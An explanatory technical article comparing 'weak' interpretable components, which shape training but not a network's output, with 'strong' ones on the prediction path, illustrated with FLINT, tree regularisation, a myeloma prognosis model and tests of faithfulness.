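# Weak and strong interpretability: must an interpretable component feed into a network's output?

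## What weak and strong interpretability mean

A neural network computes an answer from an input through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer, and hardly any of the intermediate values mean anything to a person. One response in interpretability research is to build an *interpretable component* into the network, which is a part that people can read, such as a short list of named properties or a sentence in English.

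Researchers attach interpretable components to networks in two ways. In a weak design, the component adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, but the finished network computes its answers without it. In a strong design, the network computes its answers wholly or partly from the component. Both kinds of network can show a readable explanation beside each answer, and a user may be unable to tell from the screen which kind is running. But the explanations deserve different amounts of trust, because a weak component produces a separate output that may not match the process behind the answer.

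### Both designs in symbols

The input x might be the pixels of a photograph. The first layer of the network turns x into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and so on. The hidden values h are the numbers in one or more of these intermediate layers. The last layer produces the output y, for example a score for each possible label. The *prediction path* is the chain of computations that produces y in the finished model.

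Training compares y with the correct answer and expresses the error as a single number, the task loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps over many examples.

A weak design adds a small module e, which reads the hidden values and produces readable values m:

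y = f(x), m = e(h)

training minimises: task loss + λ × interpretability loss

The interpretability loss measures how well m serves as an explanation. It might penalise m for disagreeing with y, or for naming too many properties at once. λ sets the weight of this loss relative to the prediction loss. m does not appear in the equation for y. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) states nearly the same objective, which is to find a predictor and an interpreter that together minimise a prediction loss plus an interpretability loss.

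In a strong design m does appear:

m = e(h), y = g(m, r)

Here g is the last stage of the network, and r, the *side channel*, is whatever reaches g without passing through m. If r is empty, g receives information about the input only through m.

Strong designs often have an interpretability loss too, because training must attach meanings to m somehow, commonly by comparing m with human labels. The equation for y, rather than the loss, therefore distinguishes the two designs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by requiring "causal necessity", which means that the readable components must lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

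### What a weak component changes

A weak component can still affect the network through training. The module e reads hidden values, and the weights that produce those values also contribute to the prediction. Each of these shared weights therefore has two slopes during training, one from the task loss and one from the interpretability loss. Suppose the task loss has slope +0.2 for some weight, so training on the task alone would lower it, while the interpretability loss has slope −0.5. With λ = 1 the total is −0.3, and training raises the weight instead. After many such steps the network has different hidden values, and probably somewhat different answers, from a network trained without the module. Deleting the module after training does not undo these changes.

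Training a weak component can change the network's weights, and so its accuracy. A *post-hoc explanation* cannot affect accuracy, because it is made for a finished model and training it changes only the explainer's own weights. If the programmer stops the interpretability gradient from passing out of a module into the rest of the network, the module is effectively post-hoc, even if it trains at the same time as the network.

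The weak component's effect on training depends on λ. In the example above, λ = 0.1 gives a total of +0.15, so the weight moves in the same direction as it would under the task loss alone, only a little more slowly. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, a personal essay and a weaker source than the others here, warns that the interpretability terms have little effect when the task loss dominates. Even with a large λ, the loss favours hidden values from which e can produce a good-looking m, but it doesn't require the later layers to use those values for the answer.

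### Three tests

Three tests bring out the differences between designs.

- **Removal.** Delete the component, or replace its value with a constant, and run the network again. If no output changes, the component has no influence on the answers. Every weak component gives this result by construction, whether its explanations are accurate or not.
- **Intervention.** Change the component's value by hand and see whether the output changes in the way the explanation implies. With a weak component this does nothing, so the tester has to go further back and change the hidden value or the input property that the explanation names.
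- **Labels.** Check that the component's values mean what their names suggest. A value called "has wings" may respond to sky, or may carry extra information that the name leaves out. The second fault is known as leakage.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a good case of the intervention test. Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this hypothesis, they suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the hypothesis had been wrong, the model would most likely have given a different answer. One limit of the test is that the features belonged to a substitute network that imitates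 the original, although Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect in the original model's output.

The label test is harder to pass than it looks. Researchers often name a feature by finding a description that predicts when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld note that accurate predictions don't show whether the description captures what the feature does or only something that accompanies it, and that a description of the latter may fail when the data change.

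### Two features that nearly always agree

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Let a be 1 when the background is water, and let b be 1 when the bird has webbed feet. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, a and b agree in 980. The network uses only a, and outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water. A weak module reads hidden values that contain both features, and after training it uses b. Its explanation for each waterbird is "webbed feet".

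*Fidelity* is the rate at which an explainer's prediction matches the model's. Here it is high, at 980 out of 1,000, or 98%, but the module is wrong about the mechanism in all 1,000 cases, including the 980 in which it predicts the right output. Spot checks may well miss this, because someone who draws 50 photographs at random has a better than one in three chance of drawing none of the 20 in which a and b differ.

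Removing the module changes none of the 1,000 outputs. This shows that the module is not on the prediction path, but not whether its explanation is right, since removing a module that correctly named the water would give the same result. Editing the photographs tests the explanation. If it is right, replacing the webbed feet with clawed ones and leaving the water alone should flip the answer. This edit flips none of the 1,000 answers, while replacing the background and leaving the feet alone flips all of them.

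If we rebuild the network so that y = m, with no side channel, and m really does track the feet, then flipping m flips the output every time, and so does editing the feet. The explanation "webbed feet" is now true, but of a different classifier, which disagrees with the old one on 20 photographs. The strong design made the explanation true by changing the network, so we still have no better account of the old one.

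In a worse version, the module keeps the label "webbed feet", but training has led it to compute m from the water. Its value still matches its label in 98% of cases. It passes the first two tests, because removing it destroys the output and flipping it flips the output. It fails only the label test, because editing the feet does not change m. The error is now a mismatch between the label and the value, rather than between the explanation and the answer.

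| Design | Label on the module | Outputs that change after flipping m | After editing the feet (b) | After editing the background (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, output uses a | webbed feet (false) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weak, output uses a | water (true) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Strong, m tracks b | webbed feet (true) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Strong, m tracks a | webbed feet (false) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

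This artificial example illustrates a real problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still rely on a different feature than the model does. In their construction, two numbers are always equal. The model checks whether the second is at least zero and the explanation checks whether the first is, so the model and the explanation always agree on the data. Their data has no equivalent of the 20 telltale photographs, so only artificially changing one number without the other can reveal the mistake.

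They also tested misleading explanations on people. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court, the features that law students had picked as most relevant. Then they generated an explanation that listed the students' preferred features and omitted race and gender. It matched the classifier's predictions 98.2% of the time. Only 9.1% of the students who saw the classifier itself said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. Another explanation matched 98.9% of the predictions but listed race and gender, and only 10% of its readers trusted the model. The study had 41 participants in four groups, so each figure rests on about ten people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. These explanations were post-hoc, but a weak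 module trained to agree with the output can fail in the same way, because the criterion again measures only agreement.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The bail study relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. "Webbed feet" is the more plausible explanation of the bird classifier, because it is the reason a birdwatcher would give, but it is the unfaithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone has to act on it, as when a judge consults a prediction of reoffending.

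They therefore advise against using human ratings of an explanation's quality to test its faithfulness, since people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against testing an explanation against the correct answers. In the bird example, if webbed feet always mark a true waterbird, the module is right about the bird in all 1,000 photographs, while the network is right in only 980. On that test, the false explanation would score higher than the network it is meant to explain.

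Showing that users do better with the explanations than without them doesn't help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

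They apply the same standard to designs with built-in explanations: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example is attention, the weight a language model gives to different words of its input. Several researchers had treated attention as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. The standard seems right for strong designs generally. Anyone can verify from the code that the architecture places a component on the prediction path, but faithfulness also depends on what the trained values mean and how much the output relies on them.

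Jacovi and Goldberg, however, ask for graded measures of faithfulness rather than a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful". An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. Graded measures could show that a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

### Degrees of strength

Strength is also a matter of degree, because part of the output may bypass the component. In y = g(m, r), for example, m might track the feet while r carries the background. If g just copies r, m has no more influence on y than a weak module does, even though the network diagram still shows an arrow from m to y. At the other extreme, the side channel r is empty and y depends only on m. Many cases fall between these two.

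Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure where a network falls between weak and strong interpretability. They run the network once as usual and once with the side channel switched off, by replacing r with values that do not depend on the input. Their score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. This reverses a removal test, since it removes everything except the readable part. Networks trained for accuracy alone scored low, even on a task (adding two handwritten digits) where the readable values held all the information needed and the models were flexible enough to use it. So a network can rely on a side channel even when its interpretable component would be enough.

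They also point out that a readable last step is not enough. If one number in the side channel encodes the answer and a simple weighted sum passes it on, anyone can follow the sum, but it doesn't explain how the network computed the answer.

A second measure, "concept contribution", comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that pass predictions through a module of concepts (properties people can name). It is the fraction of the total size of the output scores that comes from the concept module rather than the residual, a side channel whose contribution is added to the output. Concept contribution can be high even when removing the residual would change the prediction. Suppose the concepts add 9.0 to one word's score and 9.1 to another's, and the residual adds 1.0 to the first. The concepts supply about 95% of the total, but the first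 word wins only because of the residual. A high concept contribution is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction that stays the same when the side channel is off.

### The labels

"Weak" and "strong" are not standard terms for this distinction, and neither has a settled source. The older division is between models that people can understand directly and explanations given afterwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called these transparency and post-hoc explanation and treated them as competing notions. Weak designs fit neither category well, because their explanations shape training but don't feed into the network's output.

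More recent terms tend to blur the distinction between weak and strong interpretability. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable", "explainable-by-design" and "built-in explanations" as synonyms for "self-interpretable". They define such networks partly by their producing an explanation together with the prediction, which is also possible with a weak module. Parekh and colleagues likewise describe their models as interpretable "by design", although their classifier computes its answer without the interpreter. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, are stricter. They consider built-in explanations that do not precede the prediction "parallel rationalizations" at best, and reserve "explanatory alignment" for explanations that directly underlie the prediction.

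"Weak" and "strong" already have a different meaning elsewhere in machine learning. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed weak, strong and ultra-strong criteria for learning systems, which are described in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018). A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as logical rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach the result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still uses Michie's scheme. His criteria concern the form of what a system has learned and whether people can use it, and do not specify which computations produce an answer. A network that derives every answer from named concepts, but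 through thousands of unreadable weights, would meet only his weak criterion.

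## FLINT: an interpreter trained beside the classifier

FLINT (Framework to Learn with Interpretation), by Parekh and colleagues, is probably the clearest weak design. It trains an image classifier f and a second network g, the interpreter, together in a single run. After training, f produces the system's answer, while g takes some of f's hidden values as input and makes its own prediction in a form that people can break down into parts.

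Parekh and colleagues treat predicting a label and explaining the prediction as related but separate tasks, which have different measures of success and may need different kinds of model. They call the combined task *supervised learning with interpretation*. Its objective is the usual sum of a prediction loss and an interpretability loss, but the interpreter g must come from a family of models that depends on the classifier f. An earlier design, the self-explaining neural network, uses the explanation to calculate its answer. Parekh and colleagues dropped that constraint to avoid trading accuracy for interpretability, so their f can be any deep network.

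### From hidden layers to attributes

To build g, the designer first picks one or two of f's later hidden layers. A small network Ψ, about three layers deep, turns the values in those layers into a short list of numbers that the paper calls attributes. Each attribute is zero or positive and should show how strongly some visual pattern, such as a long sleeve, is present. A linear classifier then multiplies every attribute by a weight for each class and adds up the products, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities:

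attributes = Ψ(hidden values of f), g(x) = softmax(W × attributes)

The interpreter g is small compared with the classifier f. In the larger of the two versions, g adds 530,000 weights to f's roughly 11 million. The interpreter uses 24 to 36 attributes, depending on the dataset.

Three losses shape the attributes, which are not specified in advance. The first, fidelity to output, penalises g for predicting a different class from f. Its gradient reaches the weights of both f and g, so training can lower this loss by moving either one towards the other.

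The second, fidelity to input, uses a decoder, another network trained to rebuild the image from the attributes alone. The loss is the squared error in the pixels. When Parekh and colleagues left this loss out, g still agreed well with f, but they could find no consistent pattern behind most of the attributes.

The third loss rewards conciseness and diversity using entropy, which is low when one value in a list dominates and high when the values are equal. With three attributes, the activations (3, 0, 0) have an entropy of about 0.37, while (1, 1, 1) has 1.10, the maximum. FLINT lowers the entropy for each image, so that few attributes explain it, and raises the entropy of the average over a batch, so that different images use different attributes. Three images with activations (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) achieve both, because their average is (1, 1, 1). If all three had (3, 0, 0),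 the average would have low entropy and the loss would rise. A further penalty limits the total size of the activations, because entropy doesn't.

The full objective is a weighted sum:

prediction loss + β × output fidelity + γ × input fidelity + δ × conciseness and diversity

Training often went badly when every loss was used from the start. FLINT therefore uses only the prediction loss and input fidelity for the first two epochs (passes through the training images), adds output fidelity in the third, and adds conciseness and diversity in the fourth. The exact timing seems to matter little. On one dataset, g agreed with f on about 94% of images when output fidelity was delayed until epoch 10 of 25. Agreement dropped substantially, to 86%, only when the delay lasted until epoch 24.

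### What a relevance score describes

FLINT explains a prediction by listing the attributes that contributed most to it. Suppose f and g both classify a picture as a pullover. Two attributes have activations of 0.8 and 0.1, and their weights for "pullover" are 1.5 and −2. Their contributions are 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. Dividing both by the largest absolute contribution, here 1.2, gives relevances of 1 and about −0.17. The explanation lists the attributes whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it would list only the first attribute.

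Averaging an attribute's relevance over all images that receive a given label gives its global relevance for that class.

These figures describe g's score for "pullover", which is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 before the softmax, not f's. f computes its score through later layers whose outputs g does not use, and the weights 1.5 and −2 are not part of that calculation. A sleeve attribute could have a relevance of 1 even if f's later layers used no information about sleeves. Parekh and colleagues use g to interpret f's prediction only when both predict the same class, but that agreement does not show that the attributes contributed to f's score as they did to g's.

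The scale is also relative to each image. Contributions of 0.012 and −0.002 would give the same two relevances, so a relevance of 1 marks the largest contribution for that image, which may still be small.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the user study

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and sketches of animals and fruit (QuickDraw). They also trained g on already trained classifiers, which they held fixed. In that case g is a post-hoc explainer. All figures are percentages, and those for the joint version are averages over several runs.

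| Dataset | Accuracy of f trained alone | Accuracy of f in FLINT | Accuracy of g | Fidelity of g to f | Fidelity of g to a fixed f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

The interpretability losses did not noticeably reduce f's accuracy. Self-explaining networks were less accurate than f on FashionMNIST (84.2%) and CIFAR10 (77.8%), but about as accurate on the other two datasets. FLINT's fidelity was well above that of two explainers that use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. On CIFAR10, VIBI reached 65.5% fidelity and the widely used LIME reached 31.5%. Parekh and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, since g has access to f's hidden layers.

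The last two columns suggest that joint training does little for fidelity. With joint training, fidelity was almost the same on two datasets and slightly lower on FashionMNIST. It was clearly higher only on CIFAR10, by about four points, but that comparison is confounded because the run with a fixed classifier used half as much weight on output fidelity as the joint run.

In the user study, 20 people looked at patterns that Parekh and colleagues had generated for ten QuickDraw attributes. Each attribute had a written description, and four of the ten descriptions were deliberately wrong. Respondents agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. This is decent evidence that the attributes have recognisable meanings, although most respondents had a master's degree in a technical field. The study doesn't test whether f uses the attributes,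 because respondents would have seen the same patterns even if f ignored every attribute.

Another experiment shuffled the attribute values within each image. g's accuracy fell by 74 to 88 points, so g depends on its attributes. The shuffle cannot affect f, because f never receives the attributes.

### When the two networks disagree

At 90.8% fidelity, f and g predict different classes for roughly 1,800 of the 20,000 QuickDraw test images. Parekh and colleagues consider a disagreement tolerable if f's prediction still ranks near the top of g's output, because the attributes may then help to explain that prediction. f's prediction is among g's top two classes for 94.7% of the images and among its top four for 98.2%. This standard seems generous. If f predicts "cat" and g ranks it third, the attributes can explain why "cat" scored fairly well, but g still scored two other classes higher.

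Parekh and colleagues then looked at the cases that worried them most, the 141 images (0.7% of the test set) that f classified correctly but whose class was not among g's top three. The three in the "apple" class look nothing like apples, and all three were outliers on a statistical measure of how typical an image is. f had learned to classify such drawings correctly in a way that g could not explain. They suggest that disagreement between f and g could measure how far to trust a prediction, but leave this for later work.

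Their published averages support the suggestion. When f and g agree, they are right or wrong together, so any gap between their accuracies must come from the disagreements, where at most one of them can be right. On QuickDraw the gap is 0.3 points and the two disagree on 9.2% of the images, so f can be right on at most (9.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 4.75 points, or about 52% of the disagreements. On the images where they agree, f must be right at least 89% of the time. The same calculation for CIFAR10 gives at most 54% when they disagree and at least 87% when they agree. A user who sent every disagreement to a human checker would therefore be sending the images that f is more likely to get wrong.

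However, this argument depends only on the accuracies and the rate of agreement. It would apply equally to a second classifier with no attributes, so the warning's usefulness is not evidence that g's explanations are true.

### Why full agreement would not identify a mechanism

Even if g matched f on every test image, the two could differ on other inputs, because a test set is finite. This problem is separate from the question of mechanism. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from true equivalence, in which the simple model and the complex one give the same output for every possible input in the domain. The "webbed feet" explanation of the bird classifier had high fidelity without equivalence.

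True equivalence would remove that problem. If g matched f on all possible images, including edited ones, g would reliably show how changes in the image change f's answer. But g still might not describe the calculation inside f.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with a very small system. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. Three possible explanations are that the system works through A alone, through B alone, or through both. To test "A alone", B is fixed at 0, and the output is still correct for both inputs. "B alone" passes the same test with A fixed at 0, and "both" passes with neither fixed. All three explanations have perfect fidelity over the entire input space, although only "both" describes the system fully.

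Preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and both are simpler than the true one. FLINT's conciseness loss applies a similar preference. It makes explanations shorter but doesn't guarantee that f's calculation follows them.

An intervention separates the three explanations. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0 because it implies that A has no effect. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving only "both".

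The paper generalizes from such cases by treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model meant to give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. Anyone offering an explanation must choose the questions, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. If exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, the data are enough to identify it. If several tie, the method should report all of them, not just the one that training happened to reach.

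FLINT fits this scheme. The questions have the form "which class does f assign to this image?", the allowed explanations are linear classifiers over attributes that a small network can compute from f's layers, and the error is how often the interpreter and f disagree. Fidelity is one minus that error, and the scheme allows many different interpreters to reach 100% fidelity. Training several interpreters on the same fixed f and comparing their attributes would give some idea of how many there are.

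A newer result supports a similar point about networks that process an image in patches. Researchers often decode each patch separately to map where the evidence for a class lies. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) analyses a toy network of this kind in which one number in the weights can change without affecting the class scores. Depending on that number, the map matches the evidence, makes no sense, or is inverted. A loss that depends only on the scores is the same in all three cases, and FLINT's output fidelity loss is of this type. The toy network needs more internal dimensions than classes, and many real networks don't have that many, so the exact proof may not carry over to them.

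### High fidelity that misses what matters

In practice fidelity is below 100%, and the interpreter may miss the interesting part. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to imitate it. The imitation captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, the imitation for 67%, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data for 78%. So the imitation followed the network's predictions closely but kept none of its accuracy advantage over a simple linear model.

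FLINT mostly avoids this on three of its four datasets, since g is nearly as accurate as f. On the fourth, FashionMNIST, g is 3.7 points less accurate despite a fidelity of 91.5%.

An uninformative explanation can also have high fidelity. In a QuickDraw experiment, fidelity rose from 78.0% to 85.6% and then to 96.0% as g read layers closer to f's output. But when Parekh and colleagues let g read the final block of layers, each attribute responded to a single class. Such an explanation amounts to "this is a cat because the cat attribute is active". They chose earlier layers to avoid this, and accepted lower fidelity.

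*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, run without the proper statistical correction, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. As an equivalent check for neural networks, the paper recommends running the same interpretability method on a network with random weights. In one trial, simple classifiers trained on the hidden values of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive, with accuracy well above chance at every layer. But the result at every layer was statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A comparable check for FLINT would be to train g on randomised layers and measure how well it could still match the trained f. If fidelity hardly fell, the agreement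 between g and f would depend little on anything f had learned.

### The case for a separate interpreter

FLINT has real advantages despite all this. f keeps its full accuracy, and a user who needs no explanation can delete g and get exactly the same answers from a smaller program. (That user also gives up the warning from disagreements, which requires running both networks.)

The more important defence is that g takes its input from f's own layers. Every attribute in FLINT is therefore a function of values that f computed, whereas LIME and similar tools build their explanations without using the model's internal values. Parekh and colleagues believe that this makes g highly faithful to f, but they accept that "a complete faithfulness cannot be guaranteed", because the last parts of f and g differ.

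It is hard to say how much protection the shared layers give, because a value can be present in a layer without the later layers using it. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, offer indirect evidence from eleven language models answering yes-or-no questions. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far each model's preference between the two answers moved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the typical pair of models scored 0.72 for agreement on the answers but only 0.45 for agreement on the effects of the deletions. In the models whose internals were open, the sizes of the internal changes caused by deletions matched well (0.84), but their directions, towards "yes" or "no", matched poorly (0.20). These models were trained separately, so a g that shares layers with f should do better. The gap between agreement on answers and agreement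 on deletion effects also shrank or reversed once Chlenski and colleagues took the correct answer into account, which suggests that some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right.

### Later designs

Two systems from 2025 are designed to match more than the network's output. In *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict whether a piece of code has a bug, together with a decision tree that interprets the network. They use an output loss like FLINT's and add a second loss that rewards similar intermediate features in the two models. They report better accuracy and more reliable interpretations across 20 datasets. However, their objective also trains the tree to predict the true label, which pulls it away from the network it should explain whenever the network is wrong.

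*CAuSE* (2025) comes closer to fixing the problem in the example with A and B. It trains an explainer for a finished classifier of images and text, partly with a loss based on interventions. When an internal value is copied from one example into another, this loss penalises the explainer if its output doesn't change as the classifier's does. In most of the comparisons, adding the causal losses also helped the explainer match the classifier's ordinary predictions. A similar test would suit FLINT, because f and g read the same hidden layer. A tester could suppress the values behind the sleeve attribute and see whether f's score for "pullover" falls along with g's, which fidelity doesn't measure.

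Parekh and colleagues also mention a more direct solution, which is to use g as the classifier and keep f only for its hidden layers. This makes FLINT a strong design. Based on the figures in the table, accuracy would fall by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

Three of FLINT's authors took this route in a later system, VisCoIN, described in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024). VisCoIN starts from a fixed, pretrained f, and g makes the prediction. It replaces the simple decoder with an image generator, so people can turn a concept up or down and see how a realistic image changes.

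They also tested FLINT's g on larger images. They erased the most relevant concepts, rebuilt each image from the rest, and measured how far g's probability for the original class fell. For FLINT, the median fall was 0.25 on faces but only 0.004 on birds and 0.001 on cars, less than the roughly 0.03 from erasing random concepts in VisCoIN. Erasing VisCoIN's most relevant concepts produced falls of 0.25 on birds and 0.16 on cars. FLINT's results may be partly due to its decoder, which rebuilds large images poorly, so they don't prove that its concepts were irrelevant. VisCoIN's g classified faces as accurately as f did, but was about one point less accurate on birds and 2.4 points less accurate on cars.

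## Loss penalties that push a network towards interpretable structure

FLINT keeps a second network that can run beside the classifier. A simpler option is to train a single network with an extra loss term that measures how far the network is from some interpretable structure, then deploy that network on its own. The structure may be outside the network, such as a small decision tree that imitates it, or it may consist of the network's own units, in which case it helps compute the output.

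### Networks that a small tree can imitate

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is below some limit. Anyone can follow a small tree by hand. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, call a model "human-simulable" if a person can step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. They consider this a stricter requirement than explanation, because an explanation may list the important features without showing how to turn them into a prediction.

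Fitting a tree to a finished network is an old idea. Wu and colleagues object that nothing in ordinary training favours networks that a small tree can imitate, so a small tree fitted afterwards has to oversimplify. But many different settings of the weights usually give similar accuracy, and some may be easier to imitate than others. *Tree regularisation*, which *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced, looks for such settings during training:

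1. Run the current network on the training examples and record its predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, rather than to the correct answers.
3. Count the questions that the tree asks about each example and take the average. If it asks one question about 600 patients and three about another 400, this *average path length* is 1.8.
4. Train a second small network, the surrogate, to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights.
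5. Minimise the prediction loss + λ × the estimated path length.

The surrogate is necessary because the path length has no useful gradient. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged, but occasionally changes its shape abruptly. The surrogate is trained on pairs of weights and measured path lengths collected during training, and its estimate changes smoothly with the weights. It must be refitted as training continues, because an estimate learned from old weights can be badly wrong for new ones.

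Wu and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition and on treatment data for patients with sepsis or HIV. Their networks combined high accuracy with short trees, a combination that the usual penalties on weight size could not match at any strength. The networks were also noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data.

In *Beyond Sparsity*, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. As with FLINT, any accuracy advantage a network has over its tree must come from the examples where they disagree, here 7% to 19%. The tree does not describe the network's predictions on those examples, yet they are the main reason to keep the network. The penalty also measures only the tree's length, whereas FLINT's fidelity loss penalises disagreement directly. If the fitting procedure prunes heavily, a short tree can incur a low penalty while imitating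 the network poorly.

For some tasks, no small tree approximates the network well. Wu and colleagues then divide the inputs into regions that experts choose, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and penalise the complexity of a separate tree for each region. A doctor can then tell which patients each tree covers, whereas an explanation like LIME's, which describes the model's behaviour around a single patient, doesn't indicate how far beyond that patient it applies.

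### Networks held close to a clinical model

The outside structure can also be a fixed model that doctors already understand. In *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, will die within five years of diagnosis. They use the records of 812 patients in Helsinki, with 18 features each: age, 16 blood measurements and the percentage of plasma cells in the bone marrow.

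They first fitted an auxiliary model, a logistic regression that computes a risk from only two features. They searched all possible pairs and chose age and LDH, an enzyme in the blood. They then trained a neural network on all 18 features, with a loss equal to the prediction loss plus α times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's risks and the auxiliary model's. This divergence is zero when two probabilities match and grows as they separate. If the auxiliary model gives a patient a risk of 0.7, the divergence is zero when the network's risk is also 0.7, about 0.08 when it is 0.5, and about 0.58 when it is 0.2.

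As α rose from 0 to 8, the distance on test patients fell steadily and the prediction loss rose gradually. Most of the change came between 0 and 1. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. On the 122 test patients, the network without a penalty made 84 correct predictions (68.9%), the auxiliary model 85 (69.7%), and the best penalised network 88 (72.1%). These differences are too small to rank the models.

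Rachidi and colleagues tried a second penalty, based on the three stages that doctors sort myeloma patients into. It penalises the network when a patient's predicted risk differs from the average death rate in that patient's stage. The next table shows how both penalties changed each feature's importance, as measured by SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs. B2M is a protein that doctors use for staging, along with LDH and albumin. Lambda and kappa are two types of antibody fragment.

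| α | Top three features with the auxiliary-model penalty | Ranks of LDH, albumin and B2M with the stage penalty | Rank of age with the stage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lambda, age, LDH | 3, 5, 8 | 2 |
| 1 | age, LDH, kappa | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | age, LDH, albumin | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| 4 | age, LDH, haemoglobin | 1, 2, 3 | 11 |
| 8 | age, LDH, kappa | 1, 2, 3 | 9 |

Each penalty moved the features it was built on to the top of the importance ranking. Age is the most important feature under one penalty but ranks seventh or lower under the other once α reaches 2. The data are the same, so a high rank partly reflects the designer's choice of penalty. The stage penalty reduced accuracy for most values of α. A likely reason is that 595 of the 812 patients are in stage 2, so the penalty pulls almost three quarters of the predictions towards a single number.

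Rachidi and colleagues call their networks "interpretable by design". This seems too strong, because the network still computes every risk from 18 inputs through weights that nobody can read. The penalty is an average over patients, so it can be small even when the gap for one patient is large. With accuracies this close, a hospital that wants a readable model could use the logistic regression.

### Filters that respond to one part of an object

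*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) puts the penalty on units that the network uses for its answer. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. In the later layers of an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. Zhang and colleagues wanted each filter to respond to one part of one kind of animal, without anyone labelling the parts.

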